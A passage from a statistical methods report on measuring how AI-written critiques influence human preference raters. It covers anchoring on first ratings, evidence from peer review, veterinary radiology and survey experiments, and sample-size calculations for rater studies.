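False agreement of this kind also affects training. If 60% of raters really prefer A, but half of all raters copy a critique that favours A, the share choosing A rises to 80% and the reward gap grows from 0.41 to 1.39. The reward model then learns a strong preference where raters have only a mild one. Some disagreement is also worth keeping because it shows that people want different things. Shared critiques also increase the sample size needed, which a later section covers.

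Copying also inflates the measured accuracy of the AI whose suggestions people copied. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, which combines the share of its labels that raters confirmed with the share of raters' labels that it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unassisted raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters had seen Llama's suggestions.

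The suggestions might have helped raters notice things they had missed, which would make the assisted labels better. The published data would allow a test of this, because the researchers used two models on the same excerpts. The two models score only 0.62 against each other. If raters who saw Llama's suggestions merely copied them, GPT-4 should score about 0.62 against those raters. If the suggestions helped raters see what was in the text, GPT-4 should score nearer 0.79, which is its score against raters who saw its own suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues report only how each model scored against raters who had seen that model's labels.

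An experimenter can apply the same idea to critiques by having two unrelated critics write about every pair and randomly choosing which critic each rater sees. If agreement rises only among raters who read the same critique, they are probably copying it. If it also rises between raters who read different critiques, the critiques may be helping them notice real differences between the responses, unless the critics share a bias.

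Deliberately wrong assistance gives the clearest evidence, but neither team tried it. Even when neither poem is the right choice, the experimenter can know that a critique is false, for example if it complains that a rhyming poem doesn't rhyme. Raters would be randomly assigned to see no critique, a genuine one or a false one. If 60% preferred the criticised poem without a critique, 45% with a genuine critique and 50% with a false one, the false critique would produce ten points of the fifteen-point drop, and only the other five would depend on the criticism being valid. A developer should keep the ratings made with false critiques out of the training data.

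## Asking the same person to rate again: what a first rating changes

Recchia and colleagues asked every rater for a probability before showing any AI output. This let them track how each person's view changed, but it also meant that everyone who read the AI's answer had already recorded a view. Raters who saw that answer from the start might have given different probabilities. This difference is the first-rating effect, and useful evidence on its size comes from peer review, veterinary radiology and political surveys.

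Psychologists have studied the timing of advice for decades. An early example is *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995), a study of people who make decisions with the help of advisers.

### Why the second rating can move too little or too much

People who start from one number and adjust it usually adjust too little, a bias that Tversky and Kahneman named anchoring in 1974. A rater who first gave an answer 6 out of 7 may lower the score to 5 after reading a damaging critique, when someone who read the same critique before rating would have given 4. Commitment to the first rating also makes the score change less, since raters may want to look consistent or may not want to reopen a finished item.

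Being asked to rate again can instead lead raters to change their answer, if they take the request as a hint that their first choice was wrong or that the experimenter hopes for a different one.

These influences can cancel. In the example from the start of this report, support for A was 60% without the critique, 45% with it from the start and 52% on re-rating. If the critique never moves anyone towards A, it would persuade 15% of raters who saw it from the start. On re-rating, perhaps 8% still switch and the other 7% keep their first choice. Or perhaps 3% are persuaded, 12% keep their first choice, and another 5% switch only because they think they should. Both possibilities give 52%, so a first-rating effect near zero doesn't necessarily mean that raters ignore their first answers.

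Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested how far people will oblige a researcher. They told some participants that choosing a higher amount than usual would do the researchers a favour, and told others the same about a lower amount. In one task, students priced a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of winning $10. Those asked to go higher offered $6.11 on average, slightly less than the $6.33 average across all groups. Participants recruited online also responded little to the requests. But when the researchers made opposite requests in two conditions that should have given equal results, the larger online samples showed a false difference.

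A second rating form is a much weaker hint than an open request, so raters' wish to please the experimenter probably explains only a small part of most updating effects. It matters most when the critique has no real effect, because even a small shift would then look like one. Paid raters may also switch because they take the critique as a sign that their first answer failed a quality check, a reason the students didn't have.

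Raters can change their rating on a second look even with nothing new to read, because they notice something they missed or waver. These random changes mostly cancel out across all raters, but not if the experimenter selects raters by their first answer. Suppose every rater has a 60% chance of choosing A each time they rate an item, regardless of their previous choice. Overall support for A stays at 60% at each rating. But if a developer shows the critique only to raters who first chose A, 40% of them will switch to B even if none of them reads it. Real raters remember their first answer, so fewer would switch, but the bias would be in the same direction. It affects any developer who asks raters to reconsider only the ratings that look doubtful.

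### Reviewers who first saw a broken chart

At many computer-science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then revise their scores. Most don't change them, and authors complain that reviewers stick to their first impressions. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested whether they do in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), with 108 researchers, all PhD students or PhD holders with a recent publication.

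The team wrote a fake paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites and put its main result in an animated chart. They randomly assigned reviewers to two groups. The control group saw the working animation, in which the result climbed from a baseline of 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw the chart frozen on its first frame, at 2.23. After the frozen-chart group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and asked them to revise their reviews.

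In a real conference, a reviewer might keep a low score to penalise the authors for their original mistake, which is a judgement about the authors rather than a failure to adjust. The deliberate fault in this study removed that reason, because the authors had made no mistake. The team also told participants that the study was about animations in papers, and nobody worked out that it was about revising reviews.

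| | First score, frozen chart | Revised score, working chart | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| How well the evidence supports the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

If we treat the correction as a critique, we can calculate the three effects defined earlier. On the overall score, the exposure effect is +0.52, the updating effect is +0.39 and the first-rating effect is −0.13. On the evidence score, the revising reviewers ended slightly above the control group. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant on either measure (p = 0.61 for both).

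The null result does not rule out substantial anchoring. The spread of the overall scores implies a 95% interval for the first-rating effect of about −0.70 to +0.44 points. The trial therefore excludes anchoring of more than about 0.7 points, but the correction was only about half a point. Reviewers may have made the full adjustment or little more than a third of it.

The evidence score allows a firmer conclusion. Liu and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen control reviewer scored higher than a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group, counting ties as half. It was 0.64 before revision and 0.49 after (95% interval 0.38 to 0.59). Complete anchoring would have left it near 0.64, which is outside the interval. If the initial gap between the groups is taken as accurate, the result also rules out anchoring that preserved more than about two thirds of that gap. For the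 overall score, the probability was 0.59 before revision and the interval after revision extends to 0.61, so the trial cannot rule out even complete anchoring on that measure.

The team had aimed to detect an anchoring effect of 0.25 points and blames the shortfall on scores that varied more than expected. But that target looks optimistic even with the variance they expected, because the usual formula then gives a detectable difference of about 0.6 points for 100 participants.

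Of the 54 reviewers who saw the frozen chart, 39 left their overall score unchanged. Many of them may have had no reason to change it, since the control group's average was only half a point higher. Counting unchanged ratings is therefore a poor test of anchoring. The same applies to critiques, because a rater who keeps the first rating after reading one may have correctly judged that the flaw is minor.

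Anchoring may also vary with a reviewer's confidence. Among reviewers who were at least fairly confident, the average score was 6.00 both after revision and in the control group. Among less confident reviewers, it was 5.62 after revision and 6.15 in the control group. With only 13 less confident reviewers in each group, this difference could easily be chance, but it would be worth checking with preference raters, who often judge material outside their expertise.

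Revising a score was probably easier in this trial than it would be after reading a critique. Reviewers could accept the new chart without admitting that they had missed anything, whereas raters who accept a critique have to admit that they overlooked a flaw. The experimenter also asked each reviewer for the revision live on a video call, which may have pushed scores up and hidden some anchoring.

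### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. The AI, a set of eight image classifiers, gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional reading, then revealed the output and could revise their reading.

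The researchers balanced the two groups on years of experience and previous work labelling images for AI training, but they do not say that assignment was otherwise random. Five of the 24 radiologists they selected did not finish. With groups this small, a few unusually trusting or sceptical people could create a difference between them.

Those who read the X-ray first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 judgements, which is equivalent to about one in twenty of their disagreements with the AI. In 47 of these revisions, they added a finding that the AI had flagged but they had missed or rejected. Since the AI flagged about 11% of findings, these 47 changes raised the share of flagged findings that they marked as present by about four percentage points. The starting figure in the table follows from this increase.

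| | Flagged findings marked as present |
|---|---|
| Provisional reading, before seeing the AI | ≈61% |
| Same radiologists, after seeing the AI | 65% |
| Radiologists who saw the AI from the start | 71% |

The exposure effect is then about 10 points, the updating effect 4 and the first-rating effect −6. A re-rating study of the same AI would have found less than half the effect of showing its output from the start. But the difference between 65% and 71% has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 14 points, so these figures are only rough.

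A second analysis also supports the view that the order mattered. Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just below and just above the 60% threshold, where the AI's confidence is almost the same but only those above it are flagged. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start were 24 points more likely to mark a finding as present if it was just above the threshold, compared with 11 points for those who read the X-ray first (p < 0.01). The second group made nearly all its decisions before seeing any flags, so most of its 11 points probably come from differences between the findings themselves. That leaves about 13 points for the added effect of seeing the flag from the start.

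The radiologists may have believed the AI less once they had formed their own view, or they may just have disliked reopening a finished form. Every answer started at "no", and on a typical X-ray, a radiologist who had read it before seeing the AI's findings disagreed with the AI on about four of them. Going back to each one takes effort, whereas someone reading the form for the first time can treat the AI's flag as a prompt to look. Raters who have already compared two long answers would similarly have to choose between going back to them and moving on.

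The order also affected accuracy. On the findings where radiologists could be expected to agree most, which have the most reliable reference labels, seeing the AI from the start helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong:

| | AI from the start | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

At these rates, showing the AI's output immediately is better overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, because it gains two points when the AI is right and loses four when it is wrong. The standard errors are between one and four points, so the break-even figure is very uncertain. The direction agrees with an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Fogliato and colleagues, in which laypeople relied less on wrong advice if they had decided first. But in other experiments with laypeople,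 Green and Chen found only a marginal gain in accuracy from deciding first, and an earlier study by Fogliato and others found no difference.

Making a provisional reading did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. The median time per X-ray was 152 seconds for those who made one and 139 seconds for the others, a difference well within the margin of error, and the mean times were almost the same. But those who made a provisional reading found the AI less useful, which makes sense if it seldom changed what they wrote.

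### Survey questions asked twice

Political scientists have far larger samples. In a typical survey experiment, they randomly give some people a piece of information and then ask everyone's opinion once. Many avoid asking beforehand too, because they fear that people will stick to their first answer. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six studies that compared designs with and without the earlier question. The designs tended to give the same results, and the earlier question made the estimates much more precise.

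In one of the six, on genetically modified food, about 40% of respondents gave a different answer the second time, yet 59% said their opinion had stayed the same. Clifford and colleagues took this as a sign that many people can't remember their first answer and so can't stick to it even if they want to.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the test with 13,163 people and came to a different conclusion about bias. They ran six experiments, four of them from the earlier study, in each of three samples of American adults. For each person, they randomised which experiments asked the question only once. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the effect was smaller when people had already answered a first question, and the average reduction was 20% (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). A later version,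 *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, keeps this finding.

Three of the experiments are the most like re-rating, because people answered the same question before and after reading something new. The table gives the results for the random sample of the population, in points on a 0–100 scale.

| What people read | Effect, asked once | Effect, asked before and after | Reduction |
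|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget (support for aid) | 8.9 | 6.5 | 26% |
| Where each party stands on importing medicines (gap between parties) | 12.5 | 5.5 | 56% |
| An argument for modified food instead of one against it (support) | 16.2 | 12.9 | 20% |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The first had about a tenth as many observations as the second, too few to reliably detect a 20% reduction. Jordan and colleagues still recommend the earlier question for most surveys, because it roughly halved the standard error and a precise estimate that is slightly too small is often closer to the truth than a noisy one.

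In the experiments on foreign aid and on medicines, some people answered twice without receiving the new information in between. In the notation for critiques, the researchers measured E[Y(0→c) − Y(0→0)], which removes any change that comes merely from answering again. The 20% reduction remains after that correction. If a developer instead shows the critique to everyone and takes the simple change between two ratings, the estimate has the same shrinkage and also includes the unknown effect of rating again.

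Putting other tasks between the two ratings to make raters forget the first didn't help in the surveys. Each extra item reduced the measured effect further, by a little over 1% of its average size. The items in between were often other experiments with repeated questions, which may have made people more alert to the repetition. The whole survey also took one sitting, and a gap of a week might work better.

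Memory may still matter. Most people gave the same answer twice, and of those who didn't, only 39% correctly reported how they had changed. The earlier question reduced effects by 54% among people who correctly described whether and how their answer had changed, but by only 2% among the rest. Jordan and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the new information affects who describes their change correctly, so people are not randomly assigned to the two groups. If memory is the cause, re-rating an item after a critique would be especially prone to this problem, because raters who have just spent ten minutes comparing two programs will remember which one they chose.

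### How far this carries over to critiques

The surveys are the strongest evidence that a first rating reduces later change, because they are large and randomised and the reduction appears across most of the topics. They are weaker evidence of how much it would do so for preference raters, because survey respondents read a sentence or two about an issue they may never have thought hard about, while raters work through an item before judging it. That work gives raters more to defend but may also help them understand a critique. The peer-review trial is closer to preference rating in this respect, and its interval easily includes a 20% reduction, so its result does not conflict with that of the surveys.

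The radiologists are the closest match because they were professionals who received AI output on their own decisions, and they showed the largest loss. But their AI gave only flags and percentages. A critique gives a reason, which the rater can sometimes check, and a rater who sees the path check accept a file from "/safedir_old" will find it hard to keep preferring it. Raters' commitment to their first choice probably makes them more likely to keep it when the critique is vague or concerns a matter of taste.

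Even the modest reduction seen in the surveys would matter for training. It would shrink an exposure effect of −15 points to −12, so 48% of raters would prefer A instead of 45%. Because both figures are close to an even split, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model would shrink by more than half, from −0.20 to −0.08. If the reduction were as large as the radiologists', the critique would lower support for A by only about 6 points. Then 54% would still prefer A, and the reward model would learn to favour the answer that lets users out of the safe directory.

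If the critic had invented the flaw and A were the better answer, the same reluctance would keep more of the ratings correct.

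## How many raters the design needs

Keeping each rater in one condition avoids the first-rating effect but requires more raters. One group may by chance contain stricter raters than the other, and in a small experiment this imbalance can be as large as the effect of the critique. The imbalance shrinks as the number of raters grows, and a short calculation gives the number needed.

### Strictness, item quality and noise

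Write Y_ij for the rating that rater i gives item j. A simple model is

Y_ij = μ + βT_i + a_i + b_j + e_ij

Here μ is the overall average, β is the exposure effect, and T_i is 1 if the rater sees critiques and 0 if not. A rater's strictness, a_i, shifts all of that rater's ratings up or down, and b_j does the same for all ratings of one item. The noise, e_ij, covers everything else, including lapses of attention and a rater's particular reaction to one item. The rater variance, σ_a², is the variance of a_i across raters, and σ_e² is the variance of the noise.

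Suppose N raters work in two equal groups and everyone judges the same m items. Each group's average contains the average strictness of N/2 raters, with variance σ_a²/(N/2), and the average of Nm/2 noise terms, with variance σ_e²/(Nm/2). The item terms are the same in both groups, so they cancel. Subtracting one average from the other adds the variances of the two groups, so under assignment by rater the estimated effect has variance

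4σ_a²/N + 4σ_e²/(Nm).

Under assignment by judgement, suppose each rater sees critiques on exactly half of the items, and half of the raters see a critique on each item. A strict rater then lowers both averages equally, so strictness cancels and only the noise remains:

4σ_e²/(Nm).

A separate coin flip for each judgement achieves this balance only roughly, so it is better to fix the halves in advance. The ratio of the two variances, and so of the numbers of raters needed, is

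1 + mσ_a²/σ_e².

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) derives general versions of both formulas for experiments in which a sample of people respond to a sample of things such as faces or words.

### A worked example

In this example, ratings are scaled so that different raters' ratings of the same item have a variance of 1, with 0.2 from differences in strictness and 0.8 from noise. Each rater judges 20 items, and the developer wants to detect an effect of seeing the critique as small as 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, that effect is 0.3 points.

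By convention, experimenters aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If the true effect is 0.2, the standard error must be 0.2/2.80 ≈ 0.071, and the variance 0.0051.

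- Assignment by rater gives a variance of 4 × (0.2 + 0.8/20)/N = 0.96/N, so the experiment needs about 188 raters.
- Assignment by judgement gives 4 × 0.8/(20N) = 0.16/N, so it needs about 32.

Using separate groups therefore requires six times as many raters. The 94 per group is slightly more than the roughly 80 DeepMind had in each condition. With 200 raters and 50 items, the developer from the start of this report could detect an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations, or about 9 percentage points for choices between two closely matched answers.

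Asking each rater to judge more items helps much less than one might expect. The table keeps everything else the same and rounds the number of raters to an even number so that the groups are the same size.

| Items per rater | Raters needed, assignment by rater | Raters needed, assignment by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 220 | 62 |
| 20 | 188 | 32 |
| 40 | 172 | 16 |
| 100 | 164 | 6 |

Extra items measure each rater's average more precisely, but they don't reduce the chance differences between the raters assigned to each group. Going from 20 items to 100 makes each rater's job five times as long and reduces the number of raters needed by only 24. Even with unlimited items, assignment by rater would need 157 raters. The smallest numbers in the right-hand column are too low, because the 1.96 threshold assumes a large sample.

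Simulations in *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger, 2014) show the same pattern, using data from two field experiments on whether workers produce more after a gift from their employer. With separate groups, detecting a rise in output of about 10% required 182 workers observed for two periods each, or 162 observed for six. When every worker experienced both conditions, 30 were enough with two periods and fewer than 20 with six. For these four cases, in the same order, the formulas above give 173, 152, 31 and 10.

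Bellemare and colleagues also surveyed two years of papers in the journal *Experimental Economics*. Of the 58 papers they could use, 41 used a separate group for each condition, with a median of 43.5 people per group. In the worked example, groups of that size would give 80% power only for effects of at least 0.29 standard deviations.

If the total number of ratings is fixed, assignment by rater works best with many raters who each judge few items. But recruiting and training people also costs money. If preparing one rater costs as much as k ratings, the cheapest number of items per rater is

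√(k × σ_e²/σ_a²).

With the variances in the example, that is √(25 × 4) = 10 items when k = 25 and 20 items when k = 100.

Researchers who compare AI models face a similar choice between more items and more ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), simulations showed that the better choice depends on the metric used to compare the models. With one common error metric, a significant result required at least 25 raters even with 1,000 items. That figure is for tests of how closely models match human ratings, so it does not apply to experiments on critiques.

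### How much do raters differ?

The answer of 188 depends heavily on the assumed rater variance of 0.2, and good estimates of this variance for preference ratings are scarce. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which examined the statistical power of experiments in language research, notes that published papers rarely report how much workers vary. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that public datasets often lack identifiers linking each rater's ratings across items, which are needed to separate a rater's strictness from noise.

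Other tasks give some idea of the range. The table shows how much of the variance, excluding differences between items, comes from stable differences between people, and what that share would mean for an experiment with 20 items per rater.

| Task | Rater share | By rater | By judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on difficult questions, without AI | ≈5% | 76 | 38 |
| Attractiveness of faces | ≈20% | 188 | 32 |
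| Output of data-entry workers and tree planters | ≈70% or more | 562 or more | 12 or fewer |

The 5% is a very rough estimate because it comes from only ten people, those in Recchia and colleagues' study who answered 48 questions without AI. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, whereas chance alone would produce about 6.4. The remaining variance, 0.12² − 0.064² ≈ 0.010, is about 5% of the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer.

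The figure for faces comes from a study by Hönekopp that Judd and colleagues describe, in which 31 people rated 60 photographs. Differences between raters accounted for 15% of the variance, differences between faces for 26%, particular raters' reactions to particular faces for 33%, and error for the other 26%. When both groups judge the same items, differences between items drop out, so differences between raters account for 15/74, or about 20%, of the remaining variance.

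The same figures show that re-rating can require few raters. A rater who judges the same item twice has much the same personal reaction to it both times, so that reaction cancels too. Only the error that changes between the two ratings remains, and the variance of the estimated effect is twice the variance of that error, divided by Nm. With the figures for faces, about seven raters would be enough if the critique affected all raters and items equally, but this design would measure the updating effect.

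A developer can't safely reuse an estimate of rater variance from another task. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), the variance in scorers' strictness was 0.249 on one task and 6.343 on another. Some of that variance may reflect differences between people and machines, because the scorers included a language model and another automatic system.

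Rater variance is probably smaller for choices between two answers than for scores, because a strict rater who would give both answers low scores still has to choose one. Raters' stable tastes, such as a liking for short code, still affect their choices, but these effects largely average out if the critic criticises short and long answers equally often. The developer could run a pilot study in which about 30 raters judge the same 30 items without critiques, then estimate each source of variance and use the estimates to calculate the sample size. Educational researchers call this approach generalizability theory. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes how they use it on human essay marking, where rater strictness is a long-established problem.

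### Why comparisons need so many ratings

Even without differences in strictness, choices between two answers are noisy. In OpenAI's summarisation study, two raters agreed on about 75% of comparisons, and that figure is enough to calculate the noise. If a share p of raters prefer A on some item, two of them agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

The variance of a single choice on an item is also p(1 − p), so 75% agreement implies an average variance of (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.125. If raters have no stable differences, detecting a shift of δ then requires a total of 4 × 0.125 × 2.80²/δ² comparisons, or about 3.9/δ².

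| Shift in choices | Comparisons needed | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 170 | 15 hours |
| 10 points | 390 | 33 hours |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 130 hours |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 820 hours |

This helps explain why OpenAI gave up on comparisons when its critiques had only a small effect. If the answers are so evenly matched that raters agree only half the time, the variance doubles to 0.25, and so do the comparisons and hours needed.

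### When critiques affect some raters and items more than others

So far the critique has shifted every rating by the same amount. In reality, some raters trust critics more than others do, and some answers have worse flaws. Let τ_a² be the variance of the effect between raters and τ_b² its variance between items. Both designs then gain the same two terms:

τ_a²/N + τ_b²/m.

The rater term falls as the developer recruits more people, but the item term does not depend on N. If the 20 chosen items happen to have unusually obvious flaws, even a thousand raters will all respond to those same flaws. In the next table, the effect from the worked example varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.2, so it is often close to zero and often twice the average.

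| The effect varies between | By rater | By judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither raters nor items | 188 | 32 |
| Raters only | 196 | 40 |
| Items only | 310 | 52 |
| Raters and items | 322 | 64 |

Variation between items reduces power more than variation between raters because there are only 20 items, and it can make the target unreachable. If the effect varied between items with a standard deviation of 0.4, power would never exceed about 61%, however many raters took part. Judd and colleagues describe this ceiling as surprising and suggest that many researchers overlook it. They cite a review of studies on detecting lies, which used 80 participants on average but only 12 people for them to judge.

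A standard deviation of 0.4 is plausible. DeepMind's report with evidence, reasoning and judgement produced a 17-point gain when the AI was right and a 19-point loss when it was wrong. That difference implies a standard deviation between items of about 18 points, or 0.37 in the units used here. With 20 such items, no number of raters would give 80% power to detect an average effect of 0.2.

The solution is to use more items without giving each rater more work. Judd and colleagues suggest dividing participants into blocks, each with its own set of items. A developer could make five blocks with 20 different items each and randomly assign half the raters in every block to see critiques. The two groups in a block still judge the same items, so item quality cancels out, but the item term falls from τ_b²/20 to τ_b²/100. The number of raters needed drops from 322 to 212 under assignment by rater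 and from 64 to 42 under assignment by judgement.

The item term matters when the developer wants to draw conclusions about items outside the experiment. A developer who only wants to know how critiques would change the ratings of these 20 answers can leave it out.

### Who benefits from critiques

A developer may also want to know whether critiques affect one half of the raters more than the other, for example whether newcomers follow them more than experienced raters do. Detecting such a difference takes about four times as many raters as detecting an average effect of the same size. Each half contains N/2 raters, so the effect estimated within it has twice the variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. In the worked example, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, such as an effect of 0.3 among newcomers and 0.1 among experienced raters,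 would take 754 raters, compared with 188 for an average effect of 0.2. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes sixteen times as many raters as detecting the average effect, or about 3,000.

Comparing two kinds of item can require far fewer raters. Suppose each rater judges ten answers with a sound critique and ten with a false one. Because the same raters judge both kinds, their strictness cancels when the experimenter subtracts one estimate from the other. The variance of the difference is 16σ_e²/(Nm), and about 126 raters are enough to detect a difference of 0.2, fewer than the average effect requires. This calculation assumes that the effect is the same for all items of a kind. If it varies, the variance increases by 4τ_b²/m, so the experiment needs many items of each kind. Still, a developer with a limited budget has a better chance of learning whether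 raters can tell sound critiques from false ones than of learning which raters do it best.

### One critique for everyone

Showing every rater the same critique of an item measures the effect of that text, not of the critic in general. With one critique for each of 20 items, a conclusion about the critic rests on 20 examples of its work, whether there are 100 raters or 10,000. Let τ_c² be the variance in the effects of different critiques of the same item. If everyone sees the same critique, this variance adds to the item term:

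(τ_b² + τ_c²)/m.

If the critic instead writes a new critique each time a rater is due to see one, the variance between critiques is averaged over Nm/2 critiques and contributes only 2τ_c²/(Nm). The table takes the example in which the effect varies between raters and between 20 shared items, and adds differences between critiques with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Critiques | By rater | By judgement |
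|---|---|---|
| One per item, shown to everyone | 912 | 182 |
| Four per item, one chosen at random for each rater | 386 | 78 |
| A new one each time | 324 | 66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few critiques of each item. Extra critiques cost almost nothing if a model writes them and nobody has to check them. But if experts must decide whether each critique is correct, four per item may be a sensible compromise. A developer who has already written the critiques and plans to use only those can show everyone the same ones and ignore τ_c².

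Psychologists face the same problem in priming experiments, in which people see a word or picture (the prime) just before they respond to something else. Judd and colleagues recommend that the analysis usually treat the primes, the participants and the things they respond to as random samples. Critiques play much the same role as primes. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that anyone who repeats such an experiment should use new materials as well as new people, and often more of them. Repeating a critique experiment with new raters but the same critiques could reproduce a result that depends on a few unusually persuasive critiques.

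An example from peer review illustrates how a shared critique can make judgements look more precise than they are. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, had ChatGPT-5.1 write one critique of a paper that the ICLR conference had rejected. Four people read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, whereas the four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The standard error is 0.25 points for the new ratings and 1.03 for the originals. But the 0.25 doesn't account for the possibility that a different critique would have moved all four new ratings in the same direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the four judgements may share biases from the critique. Because the study covered only one paper, used different people for the two sets of ratings and had no random assignment, we can't conclude from it that the critique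 caused the agreement.

### Counting raters instead of ratings

The worked example produces 188 × 20 = 3,760 ratings. Wrongly treating them as independent observations gives a variance of 4/(Nm) = 0.2/N, when the true variance is 0.96/N, so the standard error is too small by a factor of √4.8 ≈ 2.2. If critiques had no effect, about 37% of experiments analysed this way would still find a significant effect, instead of the intended 5%.

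Pandita and colleagues show that the problem also affects comparisons of AI models. In one of their datasets, the same 123 raters labelled each of 350 conversations for safety. They repeatedly drew random samples from it to see how easily a test could distinguish a model that matched the human ratings from one with some of its answers altered. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each item, but 0.045 when they kept track of raters across items. In a second dataset, where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, a significant difference in accuracy required 2,500 ratings instead of 500 once they accounted for the batches.

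The simplest correction is to average each rater's ratings and then compare the two groups using those averages, so that each rater counts once. Standard errors clustered by rater, which Bellemare and colleagues use, have much the same effect because they allow for correlation between ratings from the same person. They work poorly with only a few raters.

Neither method allows for the choice of items. For that, Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model, which estimates the variation between raters and between items together. For assignment by rater, the formula in the statistical language R would be

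`rating ~ critique + (1 | rater) + (critique | item)`

The rater term allows each person to be more or less strict. The item term allows each item to have its own average rating and its own response to critiques. The model has no term for how much each rater responds to critiques, because each rater works in only one condition and the data can't separate that response from strictness. If each item has several critiques, the model also needs a term for the individual critique.

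### Measuring strictness before assignment

The most effective way to reduce the number of raters is to measure their strictness beforehand. Everyone first judges a few calibration items without critiques. The developer then randomises the raters and adjusts the results for each rater's average on the calibration items. With c of these items, the rater variance left after adjustment is

σ_a² × (σ_e²/c)/(σ_a² + σ_e²/c).

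In the original worked example, with the same effect for every rater and item, assignment by rater then needs:

| Calibration items | Rater variance left | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 188 |
| 5 | 0.089 | 102 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 76 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 58 |

Ten calibration items reduce the number of raters needed from 188 to 76. Adding ten items to the main experiment instead would only reduce it to 178. Raters judge each calibration item only once, so they have no earlier rating of the experimental items to defend.

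The calibration must come before anyone sees a critique, because critiques might change how strict raters are, and adjusting for that change would remove part of the critiques' effect. The calibration items should also call for the same kind of judgement as the experiment. For example, a rater's average score on single answers is a weak guide to which of two programs that rater will prefer.

The developer can also use the calibration scores to form the groups. One way is to rank the raters by strictness, pair neighbours in the ranking and flip a coin to decide which rater in each pair sees the critiques. This stops strict raters from being concentrated in one group by chance, which is most useful in small experiments. An analysis that ignores the pairs will overstate the uncertainty.

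If raters' averages vary more in one condition, the most efficient design makes group sizes proportional to the standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation fell from 12 points without critiques to 5 with them, much like the gap between people without and with AI in Recchia and colleagues' study. Putting about 70% of raters in the group without critiques would then reduce the total number of raters needed by roughly 14% compared with equal groups. The reduction is modest, and a developer would need a pilot to know which group varies more.

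Combining calibration with more items and more critiques makes a much larger difference. When effects vary between raters, items and critiques, the simple design, in which all raters judge the same 20 answers and see the same 20 critiques, needs 912 raters. A design with ten calibration items, five blocks of 20 answers and a new critique each time needs roughly 90.

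## When separate groups are the better choice

A developer who plans to show critiques beside the answers from the start needs to know the exposure effect. Comparing separate groups gives an estimate of it without assuming anything about how people treat their own earlier ratings.

A developer may instead want to know whether raters would change a rating they have already given after reading a critique. Suppose a company has thousands of old ratings and wants to return the doubtful ones, with critiques, to the raters who gave them. Those raters have already answered, so the company needs the updating effect, which re-rating measures directly. In the path example, separate groups would lead the company to expect support for A to fall to 45%, when it would only fall to 52%. If new raters do the rechecking, as in OpenAI's test on "flawless" answers, they have no earlier answer to defend, so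 the company needs the exposure effect again.

The choice is harder for a developer who wants to measure the exposure effect but can't easily pay for 188 raters. Re-rating is cheaper, but the developer has to decide how much bias to accept in return for the savings.

### When re-rating is close enough

The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. It equals the estimate's variance plus the square of its bias. Comparing separate groups gives an unbiased estimate if chance decides who sees the critique, so its mean squared error equals its variance. A re-rating study has much less variance, but when it is used to estimate the exposure effect, its bias is the whole first-rating effect.

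Take the earlier worked example, with 188 raters, 20 items each, a rater variance of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.8. The two variances are

- separate groups: 4 × (0.2 + 0.8/20)/188 = 0.0051
- re-rating: 2 × 0.8/(188 × 20) = 0.0004.

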